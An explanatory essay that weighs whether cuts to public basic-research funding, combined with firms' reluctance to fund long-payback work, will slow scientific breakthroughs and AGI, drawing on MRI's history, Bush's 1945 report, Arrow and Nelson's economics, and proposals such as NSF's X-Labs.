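# Will fundamental scientific breakthroughs slow as public research funding shrinks and firms avoid long-payback research?

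## What basic research is and how the argument runs

Basic research is scientific work that seeks new knowledge without a particular application in mind. Governments have paid for a large part of it since the Second World War. *America's compact between science and politics is broken* (Rogers, 2026) reports that the US federal government still supplies about 40 percent of the country's funding for it. Universities do much of the work. An old argument holds that fundamental discoveries will become rarer if governments pay for less basic research. Companies will not make up the difference, on this argument, because the results take too long to earn money and mostly benefit other people. A newer version applies this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. If AGI still needs a fundamentally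 new idea, shrinking budgets could delay it too.

### Three types of research

The statistics in this debate use definitions from the *Frascati Manual 2015*, the guide to measuring research and experimental development (R&D) published by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Basic research is experimental or theoretical work done mainly to gain new knowledge of the foundations of phenomena, with no particular use in view. Applied research is also original investigation, but it has a specific practical aim. Experimental development uses existing knowledge to make new products and processes or improve old ones.

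Basic and applied research differ in purpose, so the same experiment can count as either, depending on why someone ran it. The manual acknowledges that researchers filling in a survey may not know what uses their work could have. It also includes a middle case, "oriented" basic research, in which researchers have no specific use in mind but hope the knowledge will help with, say, saving energy. Companies do some of this kind of research.

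Basic research is the smallest of the three types of R&D. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026) puts basic research at $138 billion of that total, applied research at $174 billion and experimental development at $625 billion. Total R&D can therefore reach a record in a year when spending on basic research falls. The totals are also less reliable than they look. In the 2023 survey, some companies stopped reporting spending that did not meet the definition of R&D, and this alone meaningfully lowered the national figure.

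### From nuclear magnets to the hospital scanner

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which shows soft tissue without X-rays, went through all three types of research, and defenders of basic research cite it often. It relies on the fact that the nuclei of some atoms, hydrogen among them, behave like tiny spinning magnets. In a magnetic field such a nucleus wobbles like a top, at a frequency proportional to the strength of the field:

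ω = γB

Here ω is the frequency of the wobble, B is the field strength, and γ is a constant that differs from one kind of nucleus to another. A radio wave at that frequency tips the nuclei, which together give off a faint radio signal that fades as they settle back. Physicists call this nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR).

I. I. Rabi demonstrated nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) in beams of molecules in the late 1930s. Early in 1946, Edward Purcell's group at Harvard and Felix Bloch's at Stanford independently reported it in ordinary bulk matter. Neither group was trying to build a medical device. Pake (1993) recounts in *Nuclear Magnetic Resonance in Bulk Matter* that Bloch wanted a more accurate way to measure magnetic fields, while Purcell's approach followed from wartime radar work at MIT, where researchers moving to shorter wavelengths had run into a band that water vapor absorbs. Pake,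 himself an early NMR researcher, reported in 1948 that neighboring nuclei in gypsum crystals split each other's signals. Others found that the frequency shifts slightly with the atom's chemical surroundings, which made NMR a tool for working out the structure of molecules. In 1949 Erwin Hahn found that well-timed radio pulses produce an echo from the nuclei.

NMR research turned toward a practical objective in 1971, when the physician Raymond Damadian reported unusual NMR signals from mouse tumors. The chemist Paul Lauterbur watched another group repeat the experiment and wondered whether NMR could locate a tumor inside a patient. Physics Today's *Lauterbur and Mansfield Awarded Nobel Medicine Prize for Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2003) explains that his solution was to make the magnetic field slightly uneven. Hydrogen resonates at 42.57 megahertz in a field of one tesla, or 10,000 gauss.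 If the field rises by one gauss per centimeter, two points a centimeter apart resonate about 4,300 hertz apart, so a signal's frequency can be used to locate its source. In March 1973 Lauterbur published the first image, a cross-section of two water-filled tubes, each a millimeter wide. He had made it on a commercial spectrometer by turning the correcting coils all the way up in the wrong direction. Peter Mansfield, a physicist at Nottingham who had begun working with field gradients while trying to study the structure of crystals, produced an image of a student's finger in 1976 and introduced a much faster scanning method a year later.

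The remaining work was largely the development of machines big and fast enough for patients, with stronger and more uniform magnets. Lauterbur recalled that manufacturers became seriously interested only in the early 1980s. A company that had paid for the 1946 experiments would thus have waited some 35 years or more to recover its money from the results, a delay called the payback period, and any competitor could have read the findings in the *Physical Review*.

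Pake argues that MRI could have come only from undirected research. If the government had set up a Manhattan Project for medical imaging in 1946, he asks, who on it would have proposed to start by measuring the strength of the magnets inside atoms? His conclusion seems right for the physics of the 1940s but too strong for the whole history of MRI, since radar contributed to Purcell's discovery, a commercial instrument made the first image, and Lauterbur was looking for tumors. The OECD manual also warns that the order of its three categories does not mean that one leads to the next.

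People also chose MRI as an example after it had succeeded, so it cannot show how often undirected research leads to something practical. The chemist Mattanjah de Vries, who uses the same example in The Korea Times' *The US is likely to lose its edge in scientific research* (2026), grants that the vast majority of fundamental research leads to nothing practical. But de Vries replies that nobody can tell in advance which projects will have practical uses.

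### Who pays and who does the work

Official statistics separate research funders, who pay for the work, from research performers, who do it. According to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, the US government funded $142 billion of R&D of all types in 2023, in constant 2017 dollars (adjusted for inflation so that years can be compared). Federal laboratories and federally funded research centers performed $61 billion of that, universities $44 billion and businesses $27 billion.

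Public research money reaches university laboratories in several steps. The president proposes a budget, which Congress need not follow when it passes appropriations, the laws that set money aside for each agency. The agencies that matter most to universities include the National Science Foundation (NSF), which covers nearly all fields, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which covers medicine. A researcher sends an agency a proposal with a plan, a budget and the university's signature. Mazuzan's *The National Science Foundation* describes how NSF handled proposals in the early 1950s, and the process is still broadly the same. A program officer gets outside scientists to review each proposal, by mail or in a panel, and then chooses which ones to fund, because there is never enough money for all the good ones. The grant goes to the university rather than to the researcher. It covers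 the project's direct costs plus a percentage for indirect costs, or overhead, meaning the buildings, power and administration that all projects share. NSF's first grants allowed up to 15 percent for overhead.

Money can stall at any of these points. Rogers describes how AXIS, a proposed X-ray space telescope, lost its systems engineers in 2025 because managers at a NASA center had started moving staff to match the president's budget request before Congress voted on it. The project then missed its cost and schedule limits, and NASA dropped it.

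### Bush's report and what came of it

This system grew out of World War II. The Office of Scientific Research and Development, led by the engineer Vannevar Bush, spent nearly half a billion dollars on 2,300 contracts with companies and universities, according to *NSF and postwar US science* (Blevins, 2020). It paid the universities' overhead and let scientists run their own work. In November 1944, President Roosevelt asked Bush how to continue this success in peacetime. Bush responded with *Science—the Endless Frontier* (1945), which remains the standard case for public funding.

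Bush had already made most of today's argument. He called basic research "scientific capital", the fund from which practical applications draw. He wrote that the endowments, foundation grants and private gifts that supported medical research were shrinking. By his figures, industry and government, whose research was almost entirely applied, outspent universities and research institutes six to one in 1930 and nearly ten to one in 1940. He did not expect industry to make up the shortfall, because commercial pressure leaves little room for work without a foreseeable product. He warned that industrial progress "would eventually stagnate if basic scientific research were long neglected." He proposed a single national foundation, run largely by scientists, with stable funding over several years and no control over how universities ran their research.

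Bush also saw the objection that public spending can displace private spending, which economists now call crowding out. He thought his plan would keep the effect small but could not avoid it entirely, and judged the risk worth taking.

Bush did not get the foundation he wanted. He wanted scientists in charge and the money to go to the best of them, while Senator Harley Kilgore wanted an agency that answered to elected officials and spread its money across the country. In 1947 President Truman vetoed a bill that largely followed Bush's plan, and Congress did not create NSF until 1950. By then NIH had taken over medical research, the Navy was paying for basic science at universities, and the Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for nuclear physics. Bush had asked for $33.5 million in the first year, but Congress gave NSF $225,000. Defense and atomic energy then accounted for 90 percent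 of federal R&D.

*A New Endless Frontier* (SCSP, 2026), a newsletter from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington policy group, summarizes Bush's premise as government funds, universities discover and industry applies, and says it no longer holds. The history suggests that the roles were never so neatly divided. Agencies with a practical mission provided much of the public money for basic science, and the sharp line between basic and applied work owes much to how people read Bush's report. Stokes, in *Completing the Bush Model*, complains that readers took from it a "radical separation" of the two. A test of the argument therefore has to include defense and health agencies as well as NSF.

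### The argument, premise by premise

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Public funding of basic research is shrinking.
2. Firms will not replace it.
3. Breakthroughs depend on it.
4. So breakthroughs will slow.

Two further steps carry it over to AI:

5. AGI needs a paradigm-level advance, that is, a new basic approach that replaces the one the field works within.
6. That advance depends on the same funding.

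If all six hold, AGI will arrive later than it would have with steady public support, or perhaps not at all.

"Shrinking" in premise 1 can refer to the share of research that governments pay for, the amount they pay, or the number of grants researchers receive. These can move in different directions. The share falls when companies spend more, even if governments cut nothing, and that doesn't harm science. The number of grants can fall under a flat budget if each grant gets bigger. According to Rogers, NSF and NIH were awarding about three quarters of their usual number in mid-2026. The argument requires that the amount falls in constant dollars, or that fewer researchers get money for work that would have produced results. The fall also has to be in the world total, because a discovery made anywhere can become available everywhere. An American cut that China or Europe offsets would hurt American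 science without necessarily slowing discovery.

Premise 2 is too narrow. Foundations, universities' own funds and foreign governments also pay for basic research, and the argument holds only if all these sources together still leave a gap. If public funding crowds out a lot of private funding, some private money should return when public funding is cut. To replace what was lost, that money would have to pay for similar work and the results would have to be open to others, because a discovery that a company keeps secret doesn't replace a published paper.

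Premise 3 combines the claim that breakthroughs come from basic research with the claim that they come from the particular research a cut would end. MRI illustrates only the first claim. If reviewers could reliably spot the best proposals, a 10 percent cut would remove the weakest work and few breakthroughs would be lost. If they cannot, or if the cut falls on young and unconventional researchers, the loss could be proportional to the cut or worse. "Breakthrough" has no official definition, so people who try to count breakthroughs rely on prizes, citations or expert opinion.

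The conclusion, step 4, could mean that there will be fewer breakthroughs than before, or fewer than there would have been if funding had held steady. Suppose a field made ten major discoveries in the last decade and, with steady funding, would make fifteen in the next. If a cut reduces the fifteen to twelve, discovery has still sped up, but the cut has prevented three discoveries. Now suppose the easy problems are running out, so that the field would make only seven discoveries even with steady funding, and a cut reduces that to six. The field then makes four fewer discoveries than in the last decade, but only one of those four was lost because of the cut.

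Testing a claim about the absolute number of discoveries requires a reliable count over many years, whatever the cause of the change. If the claim is about what would have happened with different funding, the test is a comparison between similar researchers, fields or places that did and did not get the money. Neither kind of evidence can replace the other. Most people who make the argument seem to mean the second claim but cite evidence for the first, such as a fall in the number of American Nobel Prizes. Even that count is badly delayed because, as de Vries notes, prizes usually honor work that is years or decades old, so this year's winners may not reflect a trend.

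Premise 5 is true if improving current methods, including by adding computing power, would not be enough to reach AGI. If it would be enough, AGI would arrive even if public funding collapsed. Premise 6 requires the missing idea to come from publicly funded research rather than from an AI company. This is harder to defend than the same claim about nuclear magnets in 1946, because a company trying to build AGI already knows the application and stands to profit from it. SCSP adds that industry now has the most advanced tools and that AI is changing how discoveries are made. If AI systems come to do much of the research, step 4 is also in doubt, because fewer grants might no longer mean fewer discoveries.

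## The case that breakthroughs will slow

Vannevar Bush thought in 1945 that commercial pressure would keep industry from doing much basic research. Two economists later explained why. Nelson (1959), in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research*, asked why private companies spend less on such research than would be best for society. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, set out a theory covering all invention. On both accounts, even a far-sighted firm that correctly calculates its own costs and returns will turn down research that would benefit society far more than it costs.

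### Why knowledge reaches people who did not pay for it

Arrow started from the observation that information can cost a great deal to produce and almost nothing to copy. Once somebody finds a better way to make steel, society does best if every steelmaker uses it free of charge, because one firm's use takes nothing away from another's. But a firm that gives its findings away cannot recover what it spent on them. Economists use "appropriability" for the share of an invention's value that whoever paid for it can capture, and "spillover" for the benefit that goes to everyone else.

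Selling the knowledge is difficult too. A buyer who learns the method can pass it on at almost no cost, so the first sale may destroy the seller's market. Buyers also can't judge what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it without paying. The owner could keep the method secret and use it alone, but another firm might have made better use of it, and employees who change jobs take what they know with them.

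Patents help up to a point. Arrow imagined tests showing that a metal is unusually resistant to heat. In principle, a patent could make everyone who uses that property pay for it. But the news might also prompt another inventor to test chemically related metals and find a better one. That inventor would owe something to the original discoverer, as would everyone who profits from the better metal. A law that tracked all these debts would be impossibly complicated, so real patent law covers much less.

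Basic research suffers most from this because its results serve mainly as a starting point for other research. Arrow reasoned that a firm that funds basic research is likely to make money from the results only if it can stop others from using them, which slows research in general. He concluded that private underinvestment "will be greater for more basic research."

Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, stood by most of his original paper but corrected its assumption that nobody could patent a natural phenomenon. By 2006 firms held patents on purified proteins and isolated genes, although the US Supreme Court ruled out patents on isolated natural DNA in 2013. Such patents give firms more reason to pay for basic research. Nelson still thought their harm outweighed this benefit, because the owner can shut out competing researchers and a field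 advances fastest when many people try different ideas.

Arrow also found that even an inventor with a perfect patent tends to keep a smaller share of the benefit from a big advance than from a small one. Suppose a product costs $10 to make, competition holds its price at $10, and customers buy 100 units. If an invention cuts the cost to $9, the inventor can charge manufacturers a royalty of $1 a unit. The price stays at $10, and the inventor collects the whole benefit of $100. Now suppose the invention cuts the cost to $1, and sales would rise steadily as the price fell, reaching 500 units at $6. The inventor earns the most, $2,500, by charging a royalty of $5 a unit, which lowers the price to $6. Customers gain another $1,200 that the inventor cannot collect. Arrow tentatively concluded that markets are biased against major inventions.

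Some companies pay for basic research, and Nelson thought even this was a reason for more public money. A sensible firm keeps adding projects until the last one only just repays it. If other people also benefit from that last project, its total value exceeds its cost, and society would gain from some of the projects the firm rejects. The argument holds only if a dollar of public research achieves about as much as a dollar of private research. Nelson admitted that public and private research are not really the same product, so the argument was not conclusive.

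### How little of the value producers keep

The economist William Nordhaus estimated appropriability for the US economy in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004). The title refers to the extra profits a firm earns by innovating, which Joseph Schumpeter made central to his account of capitalism. In Nordhaus's model, an innovation lowers the cost of making something. The innovator keeps part of the saving as extra profit, and customers get the rest through lower prices. The extra profit fades as competitors catch up.

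Nordhaus studied how profits and prices moved with productivity in US nonfarm businesses from 1948 to 2001 to estimate how much of an innovation's value its producers keep. They kept about 7 percent of the gain at first, and that share shrank by about a fifth each year. Over an innovation's whole life, they kept about 2.2 percent of its value to society.

That figure covers all productivity growth, including growth from better management and from ideas that firms got for free. It also depends on separating innovation profits from other profits, which is hard. Arrow's reasoning suggests that the share should be even lower for basic research, which the figure doesn't estimate separately. Companies still spend heavily on R&D because even 2.2 percent of an enormous benefit can easily exceed the cost.

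*Back to Basics* (Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde, 2019) studies basic research more directly. It uses French firms' reported spending on basic and applied research from 2000 to 2006 to fit a model in which basic research in one industry can be useful in others. It estimates that firms ignore 68 percent of these cross-industry benefits when they decide how much to spend. Total research in the model is close to the best level, but too much of it is applied and too little is basic. A tax credit for all R&D therefore achieves little, because much of the credit pays for applied work that firms already do too much of.

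This finding supports premise 2 more than the 2.2 percent does, because it means that private R&D can grow without relieving the shortage of basic research. Akcigit and colleagues also attribute roughly half of the decline in US research productivity, meaning progress per researcher, to 30 years of falling public research funding. That estimate comes from a model fitted to French firms, not from a comparison of American researchers who lost funding with others who kept it, so it supports the whole argument less strongly than its size suggests.

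### Uncertain results and narrow product lines

Firms would have reason to avoid basic research even if they could keep everything it produced, because nobody knows whether a project will work. In Arrow's view, society should back a risky project whenever its average return is high enough, however widely the possible results vary. A company with one large project cannot ignore that variation, since a failure might bankrupt it. It also cannot buy insurance against failure, because an insurer has no good way to tell bad luck from lack of effort, and the coverage would give the company's researchers less reason to succeed.

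Shareholders can spread their risk by owning small stakes in many companies, but the managers who choose the projects then receive only part of the reward, which weakens their incentive to choose well. A large corporation can insure itself by running many small projects, but Arrow called this "only an imperfect solution." A government can carry more risk than shareholders or a large corporation can.

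By 2006 Nelson had come to think that he and Arrow had understated the problem by treating research too much like a bet with known odds. In many of the cases economists later studied, the people involved had not imagined the path their work would take, so they could hardly have put a probability on it.

A surprising discovery is also worth more to firms that operate in many industries, because they are more likely to have a use for it. If a piece of basic research is equally likely to prove useful in any one of 50 industries, a firm in one industry has a 2 percent chance of being able to use the result, while a firm in ten has a 20 percent chance. Nelson's example was Du Pont, where the chemist Wallace Carothers began studying long-chain molecules without a product in mind, work that led to nylon. The company made so many chemicals that it expected "any new chemical breakthrough would probably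 be of value" to it. Akcigit and colleagues likewise found that firms in France that were active in more industries put a larger share of their research money into basic work.

Nelson concluded from this that a country that wants business to do more of its basic research has to accept large, diversified companies with near-monopolies in several markets. A monopolist can hold on to a finding until it becomes useful, without much fear that a competitor will use it first. Arrow was less hopeful about monopolies. A firm that already earns monopoly profits gains only the difference between its new and old profits when it invents something, so it has less reason to invent than an outsider who has no existing profits. He acknowledged that a monopolist might capture more of an invention's value, which would increase its incentive to invent.

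### What a twenty-year wait does to the sums

Money that arrives later is worth less today, because whoever waits for it could have invested the same sum elsewhere. Economists allow for this by discounting. If research brings society a benefit V after t years, a firm that captures a share s of it and discounts at a yearly rate r values the project today at

sV / (1 + r)^t

Suppose a research project costs 100 now and yields an average of 1,000 to society in year 20, allowing for the chance of failure.

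| Who decides | Share captured | Discount rate | Value today | Worth paying 100? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 100% | 3% | 554 | Yes |
| Typical firm | 10% | 10% | 15 | No |
| Firm with full capture | 100% | 10% | 149 | Yes |
| Impatient firm with full capture | 100% | 15% | 61 | No |
| Patient firm | 10% | 3% | 55 | No |

Keeping too little of the benefit and waiting too long for it are separate obstacles, and either can be enough to stop a project. The impatient firm declines even though it would keep the whole benefit, so stronger patents would not change its decision. The patient firm declines because its share is too small, which more patient shareholders would not fix. If a firm keeps Nordhaus's 2.2 percent and uses a discount rate of 10 percent, the benefit to society would have to reach about 30,600 for the firm to break even on its investment of 100.

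The two obstacles can also make each other worse. A patent normally lasts 20 years from filing, so a discovery patented at the start and first sold in year 20 has no protection left. MRI took even longer. At a 10 percent discount rate, a company that paid for the 1946 nuclear magnetic resonance experiments would have needed about $28 back in 1981 for every dollar spent just to break even.

How bad this looks depends heavily on the discount rates. Investors demand a higher return from a firm partly because its projects are risky, while a government that pays for thousands of projects can ignore much of the risk in any single one. But if the 1,000 were the payoff from success and the chance of success were only one in ten, the expected benefit would be worth 55 to society today, and a government should decline the project too.

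### Who should pay instead

Arrow concluded that the best allocation of resources would require research money from "the government or some other agency not governed by profit-and-loss criteria." That description could also cover foundations and private donors. He doubted that anyone could calculate the right amount to spend, and suggested adjusting spending based on past returns. He also cited his RAND colleague Charles Hitch, who thought government agencies were biased against risky projects and too centralized. So the theory is a reason to expect firms to spend too little on research, but it doesn't show that public agencies will spend well.

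Governments also face a version of the firm's problem. Other countries can use the published results of research a government funds without contributing, so each government is tempted to cut funding below the level that would be best for the world as a whole, even though the benefits to other countries strengthen the case for public funding.

### Unpredictable discoveries and lost researchers

The Cambridge cosmologist Peiris writes in *Discovery is not the opposite of application* (2026) that a few rare discoveries account for most of the economic return on basic research, and that their timing is unpredictable. This is a statistical version of the chemist de Vries's point that nobody can pick the useful projects in advance. Peiris argues that broad cuts therefore "systematically reduce the probability of the rare discoveries" that matter most.

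Suppose a country pays for 1,000 projects, of which five will lead to breakthroughs, and no reviewer can tell which five. A cut that removes 100 projects at random has about a 41 percent chance of removing at least one of the five. Nobody would notice the loss, because there would be no record of a discovery that never happened. But Peiris's reference for the statistical claim is a theoretical physics paper on how such lopsided distributions arise, which did not measure the returns on research.

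Her main example is Britain's work on gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that colliding black holes send out. Public agencies funded it for over four decades before the first detection in 2015. The same groups also produced a sensitive gravity meter, which researchers have used to monitor volcanoes, and a way of turning stem cells into bone-building cells by vibrating them. Volcano monitoring and bone repair have little to do with each other or with black holes, so a firm in any one business could have used only a small part of the results. Nelson described this problem for firms with few products.

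Public money also trains the scientists whom companies later hire. *Growing Imbalance in U.S. R&D Spending Threatens Long-Term Innovation Leadership*, written by Andrews and Shaffer for the Association of American Universities, whose members receive much of this money, describes universities as doing research with uncertain commercial payoffs while educating the next generation of scientists and engineers. As with knowledge, a company may not capture the full benefit of the training it pays for, because the scientists it trains can leave for another company. A cut in training also takes years to show, because companies can keep hiring people who started their doctorates before the cut. By the time the shortage is obvious, replacements are still years away.

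Lost research groups are also hard to rebuild. Peiris reports that Argentina has repeatedly cut and restored research funding, and that scientists who emigrated did not return when it was restored. Portugal cut doctoral fellowships by 40 percent during the eurozone crisis, and senior scientists there said that this undid decades of work. If Peiris is right, a temporary cut can do permanent damage, and a ten-year funding average would not show it.

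The evidence for this is mostly testimony from scientists, and Peiris has received British public grants and sat on the council of one of the agencies that award them. The examples also concern losses to individual countries, and an Argentine physicist who moves to Germany may keep making discoveries there. The damage to world science would be much greater if many countries cut funding at once, or if the researchers left science.

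### From basic research in general to AGI

Economists applied this reasoning to computing well before companies made plans to profit from AGI. In *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the theoretical objections to public support for research and still presumed that markets alone put too few resources into new knowledge.

In August 2018, six technology investors on a panel at a Prague conference on human-level AI called for governments to fund AGI, according to Futurism's *If We Ever Want Artificial General Intelligence, Governments Need To Invest In It*. They agreed that venture capitalists want their money back, with a profit, within five to ten years, and AGI looked much further away than that. "Investors only fund something when they see the end of the tunnel," said Marian Gazdik of Startup Grind Europe, a network for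 startups. The panel wanted governments to pay until a few workable approaches existed, when private investors could take over the best ones. Nobody had a concrete plan, though some panelists suggested that governments give the money to private managers such as themselves.

This argument depends on the payoff being distant and uncertain, and hardly at all on spillovers. Futurism called AGI "priceless" to whoever owned a piece of it, so capturing the value did not seem to be the problem. Investors who ignore everything after year ten would value the project in the table at zero, whatever share of the benefit they were offered. But this obstacle disappears once investors believe the payoff is close. Futurism expected AGI to stay out of any technology company's reach until a government made it a priority, but private investors funded AI anyway. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* puts US private investment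 in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, welcomes this private money but concludes that "private capital alone cannot deliver the foundational breakthroughs." In its view, public money pays for early ideas and widely shared tools, while companies concentrate on late-stage research and products. Following Arrow's argument about spillovers, it says that even firms that invest heavily in AI spend less than would be best for society, because much of the benefit goes to others. It names security, privacy and interpretability (the study of how AI models work internally) as areas with large public benefits but limited short-term returns for any one company.

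According to the same article, a national commission recommended in 2021 that federal spending on non-defense AI research reach $16 billion by fiscal 2025, but the actual figure was about $3.3 billion. Missing that recommended target doesn't show how many ideas the country lost.

In the University of Chicago Data Science Institute's *Federal budget cuts threaten to decimate America’s AI superiority*, computer scientists Rebecca Willett and Henry Hoffmann trace generative AI to university research funded by the National Science Foundation. They warn that cuts to the main federal agencies would break up a productive partnership between public and private funding. They compare annual returns of 25 to 40 percent on federally funded research with 15 to 27 percent for the top quarter of venture capital funds. The comparison is misleading if they mean to rank the two, because the venture capital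 figure counts only what investors received. The return on public research goes largely to people who never invested in it, which is why private investors don't fund it.

Their best example of a private breakthrough that depended on earlier public work is AlphaFold, the system from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins. It learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that biologists had worked out in the laboratory over decades. A company could build the AI, but it would have had little reason to pay for decades of measurements and then publish them for its competitors. The argument extends to AGI only if the missing idea needs some similar public input, and neither CSIS nor Willett and Hoffmann say what that would be. Their immediate worry is that the United States will lose its lead in AI, which could happen even if AGI arrived on schedule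 somewhere else.

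## The case that breakthroughs need not slow

Some people who expect discovery not to slow think that how governments distribute research money matters more than how much they spend. Others expect companies and donors to pay for whatever governments drop. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, calls for an overhaul of federal grants in his report to President Trump, *Science: A New Golden Age* (2026), but he agrees with Vannevar Bush that private investors neglect research that "promises only slow, diffuse returns."

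### Committees, paperwork and universities

Kratsios accepts that review panels can tell good work from bad, but argues that they struggle to tell exceptional work from good work and often settle on the proposal they disagree about least. Officials have little reason to change this, because Congress may question them about a failed project, but they face no consequences for turning down a breakthrough.

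Reformers often cite the biochemist Katalin Karikó, whose work provided much of the science behind the mRNA vaccines for covid-19. According to Hindustan Times, NIH and other funders rejected her proposals for decades because they considered them too risky. As with MRI, people chose this example after the work had succeeded, so it is weak evidence of how often reviewers miss a breakthrough.

Applying for money also takes time away from research. Hindustan Times cites a survey in which researchers spent about 44 percent of their time on administrative tasks such as writing proposals and reports. Kratsios counts at least 270 new federal requirements on research grants between 1991 and January 2025, and says some NIH grants take up to 20 months to arrive.

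He also thinks universities are poorly suited to some problems. A standard NIH grant pays about $250,000 a year for a specified project, and graduate students and postdocs, who soon move on, do much of the work. Mapping the wiring of a mammal's brain would take a stable team of engineers and tens of millions of dollars. A biotechnology company has little reason to pay for the map, since most of the benefit would go to others.

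Kratsios wants agencies to try several ways of choosing projects and compare the results in controlled experiments. A private Danish foundation has used "golden tickets", which let a single reviewer champion a proposal that the others would reject. A privately funded American program decided within 48 hours on applications that took half an hour to prepare.

His most striking evidence concerns the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder that backs people rather than projects and tolerates early failure. Its researchers produced high-impact papers at nearly twice the rate of similarly accomplished scientists with federal money. But the institute gives each researcher roughly $10 million over seven years. Per year, that is more than five times the standard NIH grant, though a scientist can hold several NIH grants. Some of the difference may therefore come from the amount of money,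 which reformers say matters less than how it is awarded.

### Focused research organizations and X-Labs

A focused research organization (FRO) is a nonprofit start-up that hires professional scientists and engineers to solve one defined technical problem, shares what it makes, then closes. Hindustan Times reports that Convergent Research, a Massachusetts nonprofit, gives each of its FROs $20 million to $50 million and three to seven years. One makes tools for studying organisms that laboratories rarely use, and another is building a device that reads brain activity with ultrasound.

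Supporters report good early results from focused research organizations (FROs). The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* credits them with the largest map yet of which drugs act on which biological targets, and with a 27-fold cut in the cost of proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins. Such work could give other fields the kind of data that the Protein Data Bank gave AlphaFold. FROs can give their results away because their donors don't need to earn the money back. However, someone must define an FRO's goal in advance, so the model is a poor fit for open-ended research.

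In May 2026, NSF took up a similar idea with its X-Labs program. The agency plans to spend up to $1.5 billion over ten years on independent teams outside traditional institutions. A team first gets up to $1.5 million to refine its plan. Physics World's *National Science Foundation's X-Labs initiative draws fire as 'terrible idea'* reports that a team that passes review can then receive $10 million to $50 million a year for two to three years. At the $50 million maximum, one team costs as much per year as 200 standard NIH grants.

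The think tanks that promoted X-Labs wanted a broader program. IFP's *How X-Labs Can Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs* proposed 25 X-Labs, with a category for "breakthrough basic science institutions." Rebuilding.tech's *Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding* described long-term, flexible block grants. NSF instead pays teams when they reach milestones, and says it wants "use-inspired" work that leads to commercially viable platforms. ExecutiveGov's *NSF Opens X-Labs AI for Physical Systems Proposal Call* reports that the rules for one topic, AI for robots and other physical systems, exclude immature theoretical concepts. Proposals on that topic are due in January 2027, so it will be years before anyone can judge the results. But the program as designed would do little for the research that Arrow and Nelson thought markets neglect most.

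X-Labs may take money from basic research. *NSF Cuts Hundreds of Science Program Budgets by Up to 30%* (Van Deelen, 2026) describes a June memo that cut one mathematics and physical sciences unit by 30 percent from its 2025 budget of $260 million. The biology directorate lost $200 million. Unnamed sources suspected that NSF wanted the money for X-Labs, which the agency's 2026 budget had not included. Neal Lane, a former NSF director, told Physics World that the administration wanted to take whatever it could from basic research and spend it on one untested program.

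The Federation of American Scientists calls this inaccurate. It says X-Labs takes up about 2 percent of NSF's research budget, all of it from the agency's technology directorate. Spread evenly over ten years, $1.5 billion is $150 million a year, while the two cuts just mentioned total $278 million in a single year. So X-Labs probably can't account for all the cuts, unless NSF is setting aside several years of awards at once. Whatever their cause, the cuts reduced basic research even though NSF's total budget had barely changed.

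### How much reform would have to achieve

The White House has also proposed halving NSF's funding in fiscal 2027, and researchers worry that university laboratories will lose out if agencies spread less money over more institutions. Kratsios rejected that premise when Hindustan Times put it to him. He noted that the administration wants to raise total R&D spending, particularly on defense, and said that science advocacy groups "have this extreme fixation on budgets."

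Defense agencies have paid for important basic science before, so he has a point that NSF's budget isn't the only one that matters. But most R&D is experimental development, and a bigger defense R&D total could be almost entirely development. His reply would be convincing if he showed that the increase would pay for the kind of work NSF would have to drop.

Suppose the number of discoveries equals the money spent times the discoveries made per dollar. If funding falls by a fraction c, output per dollar has to rise by

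c / (1 − c)

to keep the number of discoveries level. A 10 percent cut requires an 11 percent improvement, a 30 percent cut requires 43 percent, and a 50 percent cut requires 100 percent.

Less paperwork could provide part of this. If administration takes 44 percent of researchers' time and discoveries rise in step with the time left for research, halving the paperwork would raise research time from 56 to 78 percent of their time, a 39 percent gain that would offset a budget cut of about 28 percent. Abolishing paperwork would add 79 percent, which would not make up for halving the budget. Better selection of projects could add to these gains, and so could AI, which Kratsios expects to transform research.

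Cuts also worsen the problems that the reformers complain about. Kratsios writes that when an agency can support only one proposal in ten, the noise in reviewers' scores begins to drown out the signal. Researchers also write more proposals for each grant awarded. If 1,000 researchers apply for 200 grants, they write five proposals per grant, and if the number of grants is halved, they write ten.

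Reform could therefore keep the number of breakthroughs from falling after a modest cut. The cut would still do harm, because the same reforms would produce more breakthroughs with a steady budget. That would not hold if agencies reformed only under financial pressure. The Federation of American Scientists argues that a turbulent time for funding is a good time to experiment, since pressure on grants, tuition and endowments is forcing universities to look for new models. But neither the NSF directorate that runs X-Labs nor a bipartisan bill to create a similar program at NIH needed a budget cut to get started. The directorate came out of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which Congress passed to expand American research.

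### Kealey's case against public science

The British biochemist Terence Kealey went much further than the reformers, arguing in *The Economic Laws of Scientific Research* (1996) that governments need not fund civilian science at all. Britain led the Industrial Revolution while its government funded very little research, and France, whose government funded a good deal, lagged behind. The United States became the world's richest large economy before its government spent much on science outside agriculture and defense. When federal spending rose sharply after 1940, long-run economic growth did not speed up.

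Kealey used this history and comparisons between rich countries to derive what he called laws. He argued that as countries get richer, they spend a larger share of their income on civilian R&D, whoever pays for it, and that public funding reduces private funding by more than it adds. If he is right, cutting public funding would eventually increase total R&D spending.

The mechanism is plausible, because donors and companies see less reason to pay for research that taxpayers already fund, and governments compete with them for a limited number of scientists. Kealey also disputed Arrow's premise that knowledge is almost free to copy. A company needs its own working scientists to understand and use what others discover, so it has to do research even if it mainly wants to benefit from other people's.

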